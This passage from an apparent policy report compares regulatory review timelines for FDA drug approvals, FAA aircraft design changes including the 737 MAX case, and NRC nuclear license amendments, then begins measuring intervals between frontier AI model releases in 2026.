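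Safety withdrawals are rare, so a handful of miscoded drugs in a sample of 337 could change the result considerably. Their rarity also makes a real effect hard to detect, so the lack of a significant result doesn't show that there is no effect. The evidence that deadlines change when drugs are approved is solid, but whether they made those approvals less safe remains unsettled.

*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) studied rushing without relying on user-fee deadlines. It found that approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays. About a fifth of approvals come in the December surges, according to NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020), compared with about a twelfth for the whole month if approvals were spread evenly. Drugs approved in the surges were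 associated with more hospitalizations, life-threatening incidents and deaths, especially the drugs that regulators had rushed the most.

This finding supports the idea that hurried decisions are worse, but it also weakens the case against formal deadlines. If regulators rush before Christmas with no legal date to meet, abolishing legal dates wouldn't stop them. The study is also observational, so the drugs approved in December may differ from the others in unmeasured ways.

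None of these studies shows how long a review should be. They compare drugs approved near a particular date with drugs approved at other times, so they can't show that a ten-month review is worse than a twelve-month one, or that an unhurried review would have caught the problems that emerged later. They don't weigh the harm against the benefit to patients who got effective drugs sooner, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that deadlines may have done more good than harm overall. The studies also don't cover supplements, for which reviewers already know the drug and the question is usually narrower.

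There is reason to worry about fixed review windows that penalize lateness, including any that governments might set for AI models. A missed deadline is obvious immediately and could cost the FDA part of its funding, while a poor decision may take years to come to light. Reviewers also have less reason to hurry once a deadline has passed. Letting them extend the window in hard cases would reduce the pressure but make the wait less predictable.

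The FDA may soon get more flexibility in timing its drug reviews. The changes proposed for 2028 onward include a discretionary one-time extension of the goal date, according to a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). Congress has to pass new legislation first, because the FDA's authority to collect PDUFA fees expires in September 2027.

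## Timing approval of aircraft design changes

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the designs of civil aircraft in the United States. It publishes no equivalent of the FDA's quarterly tables of review times, so the best durations come from the dates of individual programs. A drug company files after finishing its studies, but an aircraft maker applies early and then spends years building, flying and documenting the aircraft. The time from application to approval therefore includes most of the maker's own testing.

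### Types of certificate

A type certificate is the FAA's approval of a design. When the holder changes that design, it can apply for an amended type certificate, which adds the new version to the existing approval. The FAA certified the first Boeing 737 in 1967, and Boeing has added each later 737, including the MAX series, to the same certificate.

A supplemental type certificate approves a major change to an existing aircraft design without amending the original certificate. Companies that don't hold the original certificate must use this route for major changes such as installing satellite internet antennas or converting passenger jets into freighters. Under the rule reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Changes requiring a new type certificate*, a company needs a new type certificate if its change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate the aircraft's compliance almost from scratch.

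### Minor and major changes

The federal rules in eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates* define a minor change as one with no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major. New seat fabric of the same weight and fire resistance would probably be minor, while a longer fuselage would be major. A change that could make an airliner noisier needs a check against the noise rules even if it is otherwise minor.

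A company can get a minor change approved by a method the FAA has accepted, without first sending the agency any data. For a major change, it must submit the data, show that the change and the areas it affects meet the rules, explain how it showed this, and certify that it has complied. An airline can't fly with the change until it is approved, so this is prior approval in the sense used for drugs and devices.

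### Which year's standards apply

A separate test decides whether a changed aircraft has to meet today's safety standards or may keep to older ones. By default, the change and the areas it affects must meet the standards in force on the day the company applied. The company may use older standards, though none older than those in the original certificate, in these cases:

- the FAA finds that the change is not significant;
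- the change doesn't affect the part of the aircraft in question;
- meeting the newer standard would add little to safety or would be impractical.

A change is automatically significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if it invalidates assumptions behind the original approval. According to FAA guidance (2003), minor changes are never significant, but major changes may be. For example, a new cockpit display could be major because a fault in it might mislead pilots, but still not be significant.

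The FAA wrote its present rule in 2000 because manufacturers were producing fewer completely new designs and repeatedly changing old ones. The agency must judge each change together with all earlier relevant ones, which stops a company from avoiding scrutiny through a series of small changes. The FDA's rule on comparing a device with its last cleared version has the same effect. Later guidance from the FAA (2022) has a section on the cumulative effects of successive changes.

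The exception for impractical standards leaves a lot of room for argument. In 2010 the FAA tightened its standard for the alerts that warn pilots of problems. Boeing argued that meeting it on the 737 MAX would be impractical, and the FAA agreed.

### Five-year and three-year application periods

An application to change the design of a transport aircraft, the category that includes airliners, is effective for five years, compared with three years for other aircraft. An application for a wholly new transport design is also effective for five years, according to a training sheet from ARSA (2024), a trade association for repair stations.

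These periods set how long a company can rely on the standards that were in force when it applied. They aren't deadlines for the FAA's review, and an application can continue past them if the company accepts a later application date.

For example, a company applies on June 1, 2020, to change an airliner. If the FAA approves the change by June 1, 2025, the 2020 standards apply. If approval comes on March 1, 2027, the company needs a new application date no earlier than March 1, 2022, and must meet any standards that took effect between the two application dates. The review could have lasted six months or six years with either application date.

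### How long recent airliner programs took

The time from first flight to certificate is a useful common measure for Boeing's recent programs because both dates are public. It excludes design work before the first flight and includes any time Boeing spent fixing problems.

| Aircraft | First flight | FAA approval | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737-8 (MAX 8) | January 2016 | March 2017 | 13 |
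| 737-9 (MAX 9) | April 2017 | February 2018 | 10 |
| 737-7 (MAX 7) | March 2018 | August 2026 | 101 |
| 737-10 (MAX 10) | June 2021 | October 2026 | 64 |
| 777-9 (the first 777X model) | January 2020 | None by early December 2026 | 82 so far |

All of these are additions to existing type certificates. The two short programs ended before the MAX 8 crashes of 2018 and 2019, and the long ones ended after them or are still running. Airframe size can't explain the difference in length, since the MAX 7, one of the long programs, is the smallest of the family.

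The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX 7 on August 3, 2026, after what it called "almost a decade of extensive review" (FAA, 2026). *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 7* (Ryan, 2026) dates the certification program to 2018. Boeing had once expected approval before the end of 2022, according to *US FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 7* (Reuters, 2026), so the certificate came more than three and a half years late.

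Technical problems and closer scrutiny after the crashes delayed the MAX 7, according to ABC News' *FAA certifies Boeing's new 737 Max 7 jetliner for flight* (2026). Boeing's commercial airplane chief, Stephanie Pope, also cited the pandemic and the move to new certification processes. One technical problem was in the system that keeps ice off the engine inlets, which could overheat in rare conditions. Boeing asked for a temporary exemption so that the MAX 7 could enter service before a fix was ready, but withdrew the request in January 2024, so certification had to wait for a redesign. The FDA would count much of that wait as applicant time, but the FAA doesn't publish separate figures for agency and applicant time.

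The length of each program's last stage is closer to the review time of a complete application. On July 16, 2026, Boeing's *Certification progress reported on 737 MAX models, 777-9* (2026) reported that the MAX 7's flight testing was finished and its certification documents were 95 percent complete. The FAA certified the plane 18 days later. Boeing's *737-10 completes final certification flight* (2026) announced the end of the MAX 10's planned flight tests on July 28, after 976 flights and more than 2,060 flight hours. The FAA certified that plane 84 days later, on October 20, according to Boeing (2026). Neither interval is an exact review time for a complete application, because FAA staff had been reviewing earlier submissions for years and Boeing was still sending new ones.

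The FAA approved the MAX 10 after a "five-year wait" (Werner, 2026, *FAA Finally Certifies Boeing 737 Max 10 For Commercial Delivery*). The first airplane is due to go to the Canadian airline WestJet in 2027.

Boeing introduced the 777X in November 2013 and planned the first delivery for December 2019, according to Airways, an aviation magazine. By July 2026 its test fleet had flown more than 4,800 hours, but Boeing had finished only half of the planned certification testing. Many test flights are for the manufacturer's own development, and the FAA authorizes certification flights in stages.

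In September 2026, Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said that some 777X tests could slip into 2027, according to *Boeing erwartet weitere Verzögerungen bei 777X* (2026). Aviation Week's late-2026 podcast *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* describes certification as heading for another delay. Emirates does not expect its first 777X until the end of 2027, according to *Emirates 777X erst Ende 2027, Deutsche Aircraft ohne Kunden, Boeing streicht Stellen*.

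### Smaller changes under supplemental certificates

Most supplemental certificates cover far smaller projects than a new airliner model, so they are a better match for a typical AI update. They are also harder to time, because the FAA doesn't publish a median and the available figures are rules of thumb from companies that do this work. Those companies estimate several months for a simple equipment installation and a year or more for a project such as a freighter conversion. The estimates usually include the applicant's engineering and testing, and companies measure from different starting points. They are enough to establish that the wait is usually months rather than weeks, but too rough for calculating releases per review.

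### Company staff who act for the FAA

Federal law lets the FAA delegate much of its checking to qualified people outside the agency. Some are independent engineers, and others work for the manufacturer in a unit that the FAA has authorized to act on its behalf. A Boeing engineer in such a unit might check a colleague's stress calculation and sign a finding that the part meets the rule. Boeing pays the engineer, but the engineer is supposed to apply the FAA's standards.

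According to the US Government Accountability Office, such delegates do more than 90 percent of FAA certification work. When the FAA reviewed the original MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees had this role, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them.

Delegation makes the FAA's recorded review times shorter than the total time spent checking a change. If a company's delegated engineer spends three weeks on a change and the FAA accepts the finding in two days, the agency's records show a two-day review. Some companies with delegated authority can issue supplemental certificates themselves, so the FAA may spend almost no time on each change. However, an engineer whose employer wants to ship the product is less independent than an outside reviewer, so three weeks of that engineer's work shouldn't count as three weeks of FAA work.

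The FAA also delegates the final inspection of individual airplanes, which does not affect how long it takes to approve a design. It stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for MAX jets in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing certificates for some of these airplanes, with the company and the agency alternating weeks (FAA, 2025).

### How the 737 MAX went through review

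Boeing applied for the 737 MAX's amended certificate in January 2012 and received it in March 2017, a little over five years later. The FAA told Congress that its staff had spent 110,000 hours on the review and taken part in 297 test flights. The review was long by most standards, but the FAA missed the danger posed by one piece of the plane's software.

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted farther forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep maneuvers. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. The early version worked only at high speed and only when signals showed both a steep angle to the airflow and a high g-force. It could move the tail by no more than 0.6 degrees at a time.

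In 2016, after test flights, Boeing extended its MCAS flight-control software to low speeds. It removed the requirement for high g-force before MCAS could activate, and raised the limit on each stabilizer movement to 2.5 degrees, about four times the earlier limit. A faulty reading from one sensor could then activate MCAS, which could activate again after the pilots had countered it. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and respond within seconds.

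The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing never sent the FAA certification documents detailing this expansion. FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training said they did not. Boeing also asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the agency agreed. Boeing had a strong commercial reason to present the software as minor, because it wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from older 737s to the MAX without simulator training.

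Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights a false sensor reading set off MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down.

The 737 MAX is the best-known case of a regulator misclassifying a design change. Because Boeing was amending an old certificate, reviewers concentrated on what differed from the previous 737. Boeing described MCAS as an addition to an existing trim function and said it would rarely activate, so the FAA did not make it a priority. By the time Boeing gave the software more power, reviewers had already classed it as unimportant. Delegation added to the problem, as the inspector general found that the share of certification plans the FAA handed over to Boeing rose from about a third early in the program to nearly nine in ten by late 2016.

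An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA should look at how changes affect the whole aircraft, not assess each one separately. Some critics go further and argue that the MAX should have needed a new type certificate. That would have widened the review and forced Boeing to meet the 2010 alert standard. But it might not have caught the expansion of MCAS, which came late, because company engineers would still have done much of the checking. A rule that reopened the safety assessment whenever a system gained power or a new operating range would have addressed the failure more directly. Any AI scheme modeled on the FAA would face the same problem when a developer changes a model after reviewers have decided how closely to look at it.

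### The grounding and the 2020 law

The FAA grounded the MAX on March 13, 2019, and cleared it to fly again on November 18, 2020, about 20 months later. Boeing had started work on a software fix soon after the first crash and initially expected to finish quickly. The revised MCAS compared readings from both sensors, activated only once per event and left pilots able to overpower it. But the review widened well beyond MCAS, and in 2019 simulator tests exposed a separate weakness in the flight-control computers. The FAA took those 20 months to approve the aircraft again after its original safety assessment had turned out to be wrong, so they are not a typical time for reviewing a software change.

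The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can move the flight controls without the pilot's input. The FAA must approve the individual company employees who act for it, and it can't delegate findings on certain critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. The FAA says that for the MAX 7 it performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and cockpit alerts.

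The law also required any new airliner not certified within two years to meet the modern alert standard. The MAX 7 and MAX 10 missed that deadline, but in December 2022 Congress let them keep their older alert system on the condition that Boeing add safety features to the whole MAX fleet. According to the FAA, these include a synthetic "enhanced angle-of-attack" system, which further checks the sensors, and a way to shut off false stall and overspeed warnings. Under the plan published by the FAA (2025), newly built MAX jets must have these features starting one year after the MAX 10's approval, so from October 2027. Boeing says it will also install them on jets already in service.

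### Grouping changes into blocks

Aircraft makers often collect changes and introduce them as a block, starting with a particular airplane on the production line or in a scheduled software version. Retesting is expensive, so it makes sense to test several changes together. Airlines also prefer a few standard versions, because mechanics and pilots must know exactly what is on each aircraft.

Blocks reduce the number of reviews without making each review faster. Suppose a manufacturer finishes a change every 10 days and each review takes 90 days. If it files every change separately, nine reviews will be open on average. If it files a block of nine changes every 90 days, and the review still takes 90 days, one will be open. However, changes will then wait an average of 40 days before filing. A block may also take longer to review than a single change, because its changes can interact.

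A manufacturer that groups design changes needs a reliable way to identify the ones that can't wait, as the 737 MAX shows. In 2017 Boeing discovered that an alert meant to tell pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed worked only on jets with an optional display. The company decided that this was not a safety problem and left the repair for a software update planned for 2020. The Lion Air jet that crashed in 2018 had no working alert, and Indonesian investigators listed this among the contributing factors.

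### Urgent fixes

The FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to the aircraft's operators, for a dangerous fault. In an emergency it can skip the usual public notice and comment. The directive may ground the aircraft, limit how pilots fly it, or require an inspection or repair. If the FAA decides the design must change, the manufacturer has to submit a new design for approval and then give every operator the details.

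This lets the FAA act on the danger before anyone has finished a permanent fix. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, it ordered airlines to add instructions for handling a runaway tail stabilizer to the MAX flight manual. The revised software took two more years. The instructions were not enough to prevent the Ethiopian Airlines crash four months after the order.

A fix can take much less time if an earlier approved version exists. On October 30, 2025, an Airbus A320 operated by JetBlue pitched down without a command from its pilots. Airbus traced the problem to a recent version of flight-control software that solar radiation could corrupt. On November 28, European regulators ordered airlines to address it before the next flight. About 6,000 jets were affected, and airlines could fix most of them by reloading the previous software, which took a few hours per aircraft. By December 1, Airbus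 had fewer than 100 left to fix. Regulators had already certified the older version, so airlines did not have to wait for a new design review.

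## Timing nuclear license amendments

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses each commercial reactor to run within set limits, such as a maximum power level or the number of days it may operate with a backup pump out of service. Many of these limits are in the plant's technical specifications, which are part of the license. To change them, the company that runs the plant needs a license amendment, the nuclear equivalent of a device or drug supplement. Companies make many other changes on their own authority under a federal rule, 10 CFR 50.59.

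### From request to decision

A company with a complicated request usually meets with NRC staff before filing so that it can address their concerns in the application, according to *License Amendment Review Process*, an NRC slide presentation (Boyle, 2019). After the company files, the staff take about 30 days to check that the request is complete enough to review, a step called the acceptance review.

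The NRC also announces the request in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Until late 2026, the public had 30 days to comment and 60 days to request a hearing, according to the NRC. Since December 3, 2026, the deadline for requesting a hearing has been 45 days for most amendments and 30 days for smaller power increases, according to *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings* by the investment writer Gayed (2026).

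The staff then decide whether the amendment involves a "significant hazards consideration". It does if the change would do any of the following:

- significantly increase the probability or consequences of an accident the plant has already analyzed;
- create the possibility of a new or different kind of accident;
- significantly reduce a margin of safety.

If the change does none of these, the NRC may issue the amendment and put it into effect at once, even if someone has asked for a hearing. Any hearing takes place afterward. If the change does involve significant hazards, the NRC must offer a hearing first, under the rule reproduced by FindLaw. The finding affects only the timing of a hearing, so the staff can still refuse a request that poses no significant hazard.

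This arrangement dates from a lawsuit by Steven Sholly, who objected when the NRC let the damaged Three Mile Island plant vent radioactive gas without a hearing. A federal court ruled in 1980 that the NRC had to hold requested hearings before amendments took effect. Congress changed the law in 1983. NRC staff still call the public announcements "Sholly notices".

While the notice periods run, engineers review the request, send the company questions, and sometimes audit its calculations or visit the plant. They record their conclusions in a safety evaluation, and the NRC grants or denies the amendment. The NRC's clock keeps running while the company answers questions, unlike the clock for a 510(k) medical device. In fiscal year 2022 the agency missed a target because an applicant replied late.

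Suppose a plant wants permission to run for up to seven days, instead of three, with one backup pump out of service. It files a complete request on day 0, NRC staff accept it on day 30, and the agency publishes its notice on day 45. The hearing window closes on day 90. The target date for the safety evaluation is around day 395, so the public's part of the process takes up little of the wait.

### Targets for routine amendments and power uprates

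A power uprate is a license amendment that raises the maximum power at which a reactor may run. The smallest kind, a measurement uncertainty recapture, usually adds less than 2 percent. More precise instruments let the company safely run the reactor closer to the limit it has already analyzed. A stretch uprate adds up to about 7 percent, mostly by using margin in the existing equipment. An extended uprate can add as much as 20 percent and often requires new turbines or pumps.

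The NRC sets these targets for operating reactors:

| Amendment | Target after acceptance |
|---|---|
| Emergency or exigent | 1 month |
| Measurement uncertainty recapture uprate | 6 months |
| Standard industry-wide change to technical specifications, by a streamlined process | 7 months |
| Stretch uprate | 9 months |
| Extended uprate | 12 months |
| Most others | 12 months |

The targets run from the end of the acceptance review to the final safety evaluation. Adding the acceptance review gives a planning figure of about 13 months for a routine amendment and 7 months for the smallest uprate. An uprate can take less time than a routine change because the NRC has seen many similar requests and the question is narrow.

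The NRC can also finish a safety evaluation on time and still issue its decision late. This happened in early 2026 with six licensing actions of other kinds, because the government shutdown the previous autumn had delayed the paperwork.

### How long amendments actually take

The agency publishes the share of amendments it finishes on time but not their average duration. NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2026) gives these figures for operating reactors:

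| Quarter | Requests filed | Reviews completed | Open at end of quarter | Within the NRC's target | Within the schedule given to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 98 | 111 | 192 | 100% | 94.6% |
| October–December 2025 | 100 | 41 | 256 | 100% | 90.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 145 | 124 | 278 | 98.4% | 60.5% |
| April–June 2026 | 113 | 79 | 310 | 100% | 93.5% |

The "within target" column overstates how many reviews met the current target. In May 2025 the NRC cut its target for most amendments from 24 months to 12, but it still counts a review as on time if it met the target in force when the staff accepted the request. Nine reviews in the last three quarters took longer than 12 months but counted as on time under this rule. Judged by the new target, the share on time would still be above 90 percent in every quarter.

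The last column compares each review's completion date with the date the staff gave the company when they accepted its request. The poor result for January to March 2026 mostly reflects short delays. Most of the 49 late amendments missed their dates by only a few days, and only six overran their schedules by more than a tenth.

The table also allows a rough estimate of the average review length. In a steady queue, the average length in days is the number of open reviews divided by the number filed per day. An average of 259 amendments were open at the ends of the four quarters. Companies filed 456 requests over the year, and the NRC completed 355. Dividing 259 by the daily number filed gives about 207 days, and dividing by the daily number completed gives about 266. Adding 30 days for acceptance brings the average to roughly 240 to 300 calendar days.

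This estimate is uncertain because the queue was growing and the figures mix uprates with routine amendments, but it is more realistic than the 13-month planning figure for a typical request. It also fits the NRC's *Semiannual Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties*, which found that reactor licensing reviews in fiscal year 2025 used an average of 87 percent of their scheduled time.

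### Emergency and exigent amendments

The NRC can skip the usual notice in an emergency, when a plant would have to shut down or reduce power, or couldn't restart or return to full power, unless the NRC acted quickly. The amendment must also involve no significant hazards. The company has to explain why it couldn't have avoided the emergency, since otherwise it could get a faster review by filing late.

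The NRC uses exigent amendments when it has some time but not enough for the full 30-day comment period. The NRC then either publishes a notice allowing at least two weeks for comment or uses local media to alert people near the plant.

The operator of Palo Verde, a plant in Arizona, used the emergency route twice within two weeks. On December 15, 2016, one of Unit 3's two emergency diesel generators, which power safety equipment if the grid fails, broke down during a test. The technical specifications allowed the reactor to run for 10 days without it, so the company had until December 25 to fix the generator or shut down the reactor. It requested an extension to 21 days on December 21, and the NRC granted it on December 23. The repair turned out to need much longer, so the company asked for a total of 62 days on December 30. The NRC answered on January 4, 2017, a day before the first extension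 ran out.

The two reviews took two and five days. NRC staff could work that fast because they were deciding whether one reactor could safely run for a few more weeks with its other generator and some temporary backup equipment. The approvals also expired automatically. A permanent change to the 10-day limit would have gone through the ordinary process.

For shorter-term problems, the NRC can issue a notice of enforcement discretion, a temporary decision not to enforce a license limit while it considers a lasting solution.

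### Changes under 10 CFR 50.59

Most changes at a nuclear plant never become amendment requests. Under 10 CFR 50.59, a company may change its plant or procedures, or run a test, without prior approval if the change leaves the technical specifications alone and passes eight criteria. The company compares the change with its safety analysis report, a long document that describes the plant and the accidents it must withstand. It needs an amendment if the change would:

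- make an accident in the report more than minimally more frequent;
- make a malfunction of equipment important to safety more than minimally more likely;
- more than minimally increase the radiation released in such an accident;
- more than minimally increase the radiation released after such a malfunction;
- create the possibility of a different type of accident;
- create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result;
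- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material, such as the metal cladding around the fuel;
- replace a calculation method that the report relies on with one that the NRC hasn't approved for the purpose.

The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, quantifies "minimal" in guidance that the NRC endorsed in 2000. A change may generally raise an accident's frequency by up to 10 percent, or at most double the likelihood of a malfunction. It may also use up to a tenth of the gap between the current calculated radiation dose and the legal limit, subject to a separate ceiling for each type of accident. If the calculated dose were 5 rem and the limit 25, one change could add 2 rem. The next change would start from 7 rem, so a series of small changes can use up much of the margin. The FDA's rule for devices is stricter about such accumulation,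 because a company must compare each new version with the last one the agency cleared.

A plant's engineers first check whether another rule already governs the change. They then screen it by asking whether it could adversely affect anything the safety analysis report describes. The review of a worn pump motor's replacement with an equivalent one would normally end at this step, with a short written justification. A change that could have an adverse effect gets a full evaluation against the eight criteria. If a company wanted to install the same digital controller in two backup systems that previously had separate analog ones, a software fault could disable both at once. The report may not have considered that result, so the company would probably need an amendment.

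A change that passes the company's evaluation is a record-only change. The company keeps the evaluation and sends the NRC a summary at least every two years, and NRC inspectors check a sample. The NRC's review time is zero, though the company's engineers may have spent weeks on the evaluation.

The NRC's status reports count amendment requests but not changes made under 50.59, so there is no reliable national ratio between the two. The 456 requests filed in the year to June 2026 come to almost five for each of the 95 operating reactors. The two-yearly summaries of 50.59 changes include only those that received a full evaluation, typically single digits or low tens per plant. The ratio of these changes to amendment requests is probably somewhere near one to one. The summaries omit screened-out changes, which are far more numerous. If a reactor's engineers screened out a hypothetical 300 changes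 a year, about 60 would go ahead for every amendment request.

### The San Onofre steam generators

The San Onofre plant in California is the best-known test of 50.59. Its owner, Southern California Edison, replaced the steam generators in Units 2 and 3 and restarted the reactors in 2010 and 2011. In a steam generator, hot radioactive water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils the clean water around them. The tubes are one of the barriers that keep radioactive material inside the plant.

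Edison treated the project largely as a like-for-like replacement. The new generators, made by Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, fit in the same space and did the same work, but each had 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350. Mitsubishi also used a different tube alloy, redesigned the tube supports and removed a central supporting column. Edison evaluated these differences under 50.59 and concluded that the new design didn't need NRC approval. Edison did request related changes to its technical specifications, which the NRC approved in 2009, but that review didn't cover the design as a whole.

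On January 31, 2012, a tube in Unit 3 leaked after less than a year of operation, and the operators shut the reactor down. The leak released too little radioactive gas to endanger anyone. Inspectors then found that tubes had been vibrating and wearing against one another, and eight failed pressure tests. Steam had flowed through parts of the generators much faster than Mitsubishi's computer model predicted, and the supports didn't stop the tubes from moving in one direction. Unit 2, already shut for refueling, also had unusual wear.

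Edison proposed restarting Unit 2 at 70 percent power for five months. In May 2013, an NRC licensing board ruled that the agency's review of the restart plan amounted to a license amendment, which gave the public a right to a hearing. On June 7, 2013, Edison announced that it would permanently close both reactors, citing uncertainty over when Unit 2 could run again. They had been out of service for more than 16 months.

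Later inquiries reached different conclusions about Edison's decision to proceed without an amendment. An NRC inspection team reported in July 2012 that Edison had reviewed the major design changes in line with 50.59, though it left open whether the company had departed from an approved calculation method. In 2014, the NRC's inspector general found that agency inspectors had missed weaknesses in Edison's evaluation in 2009, and that NRC officials disagreed about whether the company should have sought an amendment. A 2015 staff review recommended clearer guidance and better training on the rule. The NRC's main enforcement action against Edison was for failing to check Mitsubishi's flow calculations properly.

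The 50.59 criteria depend on the company's own predictions. San Onofre's safety analysis report already included a broken steam generator tube among its accidents, so Edison had to judge whether the new design made one more likely. It had reason to think not, because the new alloy resisted corrosion better and the flow model predicted no dangerous vibration. Even a careful evaluation that relied on a wrong prediction would have allowed the design without a license amendment.

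The rule may also have influenced the design. According to Mitsubishi's root-cause report, its engineers knew that the steam would be unusually dry, which makes vibration worse, and considered changes to reduce this. They rejected the changes for several reasons, including that the changes might make the generators harder to justify under 50.59. An exemption from review can give engineers a reason to keep a design close to the old one even when a larger change would be safer.

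A full amendment review might not have caught the error, since the staff would have had to question a computer model that the manufacturer trusted. But saving time was a weak reason to avoid review. Edison ordered the generators in 2004, so even a two-year review could have run alongside several years of design and manufacturing without delaying the project much.

### What changed between 2024 and 2026

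The ADVANCE Act, which Congress wrote to speed up nuclear licensing, became law in July 2024. It revised the NRC's performance and reporting requirements and ordered a faster schedule for certain new reactors at existing sites, but it didn't set a deadline for ordinary amendments.

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to replace its nonbinding schedules with fixed deadlines, including at most 18 months for a decision on a new reactor and one year for a decision to keep an existing one running. The order did not specify a deadline for amendments. The same day, the NRC shortened its targets, by about 47 percent on average according to the agency, and chose 12 months for most amendments.

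These targets are still not the fixed deadlines the order called for. The order's periods run from the first required step to the final decision, while the NRC's run from acceptance to the safety evaluation. An 18-month review under the NRC's definition could therefore exceed the order's limit. If the staff miss a target by enough, the law requires the NRC to report the delay to Congress.

By early December 2026 the main changes stood as follows:

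| Change | Status |
|---|---|
| Shorter review targets | In effect since May 23, 2025 |
| More routine actions excused from environmental review | In effect since April 29, 2026 |
| Caps on the fees the NRC charges for each review | In effect since October 1, 2026 |
| Use of test data from Energy Department and military reactors | In effect since November 25, 2026 |
| New hearing schedules | In effect since December 3, 2026, for cases announced from that date |
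| Broad rewrite of reactor licensing and oversight rules | Proposed in July 2026 |
| Binding deadlines for final decisions | Left to a future rule |

The description of the environmental change comes from *NRC Amends and Expands NEPA Categorical Exclusions for Routine Licensing Actions* (2026), a summary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. The date for the test-data rule comes from *Up & Atom*, a blog by the law firm Morgan Lewis. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists February 2027 as the expected date for the final version of the broad rewrite. In September, Murphy (2026) reported in *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expects the overhaul to continue "well into next year".

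The fee caps may matter more than they appear to because they give the NRC a reason to finish reviews sooner. The agency normally bills companies by the hour, so a longer review brings in more money. With a cap, it can't bill the company for the extra hours.

The hearing rule sets a target of 217 days from the hearing notice for most amendments and 147 to 162 for the smaller uprates. Hearings will now start once a licensing board admits a challenge, instead of after the staff finish their review, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). The rule will do little to shorten the wait for a typical amendment, because the NRC expects only about 15 licensing cases of all kinds to draw hearing requests each year, and an amendment without significant hazards can take effect before its hearing.

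The NRC has shown it can work faster. In April 2026 it finished what it called its fastest license renewal ever, for the Robinson plant in South Carolina. But the number of open amendment requests rose by 61 percent in the nine months to June 2026, while the agency lost 357 employees and hired 72. If these trends continue, the NRC will have to miss its 12-month target more often or examine each request less closely.

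## Measuring the interval between frontier AI releases

The NRC counts every amendment request it receives. No authority keeps a similar count of AI releases, so anyone measuring the interval between them has to collect dates from developers' own notes and decide which releases to count. Depending on that decision, the interval for a single developer can range from a few days to more than two months.

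### Building a release record

Dating releases usually requires more than one log, because developers keep separate notes for their consumer apps and for the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses a model. OpenAI's model release notes list an update to GPT-5.5 Instant but not the launch of GPT-5.5. OpenAI's API *Changelog* does list GPT-5.5, under April 24, 2026, one day after the launch.

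A model can have several release dates. OpenAI launched the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026, but added it to the API on February 24. On September 3 it opened GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organizations and planned broader access over the following days, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. GPT-6 didn't become the standard model in ChatGPT's ordinary chat tab until October 7. Google gave Gemini 4 Carbon to selected cybersecurity defenders in late October and to subscribers, developers and businesses on November 10, according to *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026).

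Some models never get a general release. Google's changelog for the Gemini API lists Gemini 3.1 Pro as a preview from February 19 and shows no general release for it by October 13, when Google launched Gemini 4 Argon. Counting only general releases would leave out the Pro model that customers had been using for almost eight months.

The figures below use the general release date where a developer gives one and the launch date otherwise. If a company launches several models on one day, they count as one launch. The figures exclude image, voice and video models, and models available only to approved organizations.

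The mean interval is the number of days from the first launch to the last, divided by the number of launches minus one. The dates in between don't affect it, so it depends a good deal on the choice of starting point.

### Anthropic's launches in 2026

Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, sells Claude models in several lines. Fable is the most capable line on general sale, and Opus, Sonnet and Haiku are progressively cheaper. The dates below come from Anthropic's *Release notes* for its apps, except Fable 5.2's, which comes from the *Claude Platform release notes*.

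| Model | Launch | Days since any Claude launch | Days since the last launch in the same line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | February 5 | 73 | 73 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | February 17 | 12 | 141 |
| Opus 4.7 | April 16 | 58 | 70 |
| Opus 4.8 | May 28 | 42 | 42 |
| Fable 5 | June 9 | 12 | new line |
| Sonnet 5 | June 30 | 21 | 133 |
| Opus 5 | July 24 | 24 | 57 |
| Fable 5.1 | September 1 | 39 | 84 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 22 | 21 | 60 |
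| Sonnet 5.5 | September 28 | 6 | 90 |
| Haiku 5.5 | October 7 | 9 | 357 |
| Fable 5.2 | November 9 | 33 | 69 |

The six launches from Opus 5 to Fable 5.2 span 108 days, so the mean interval is about 22 days. Starting with Opus 4.6 in February would give a mean of 25 days, and starting with Opus 5.5 in September would give 16.

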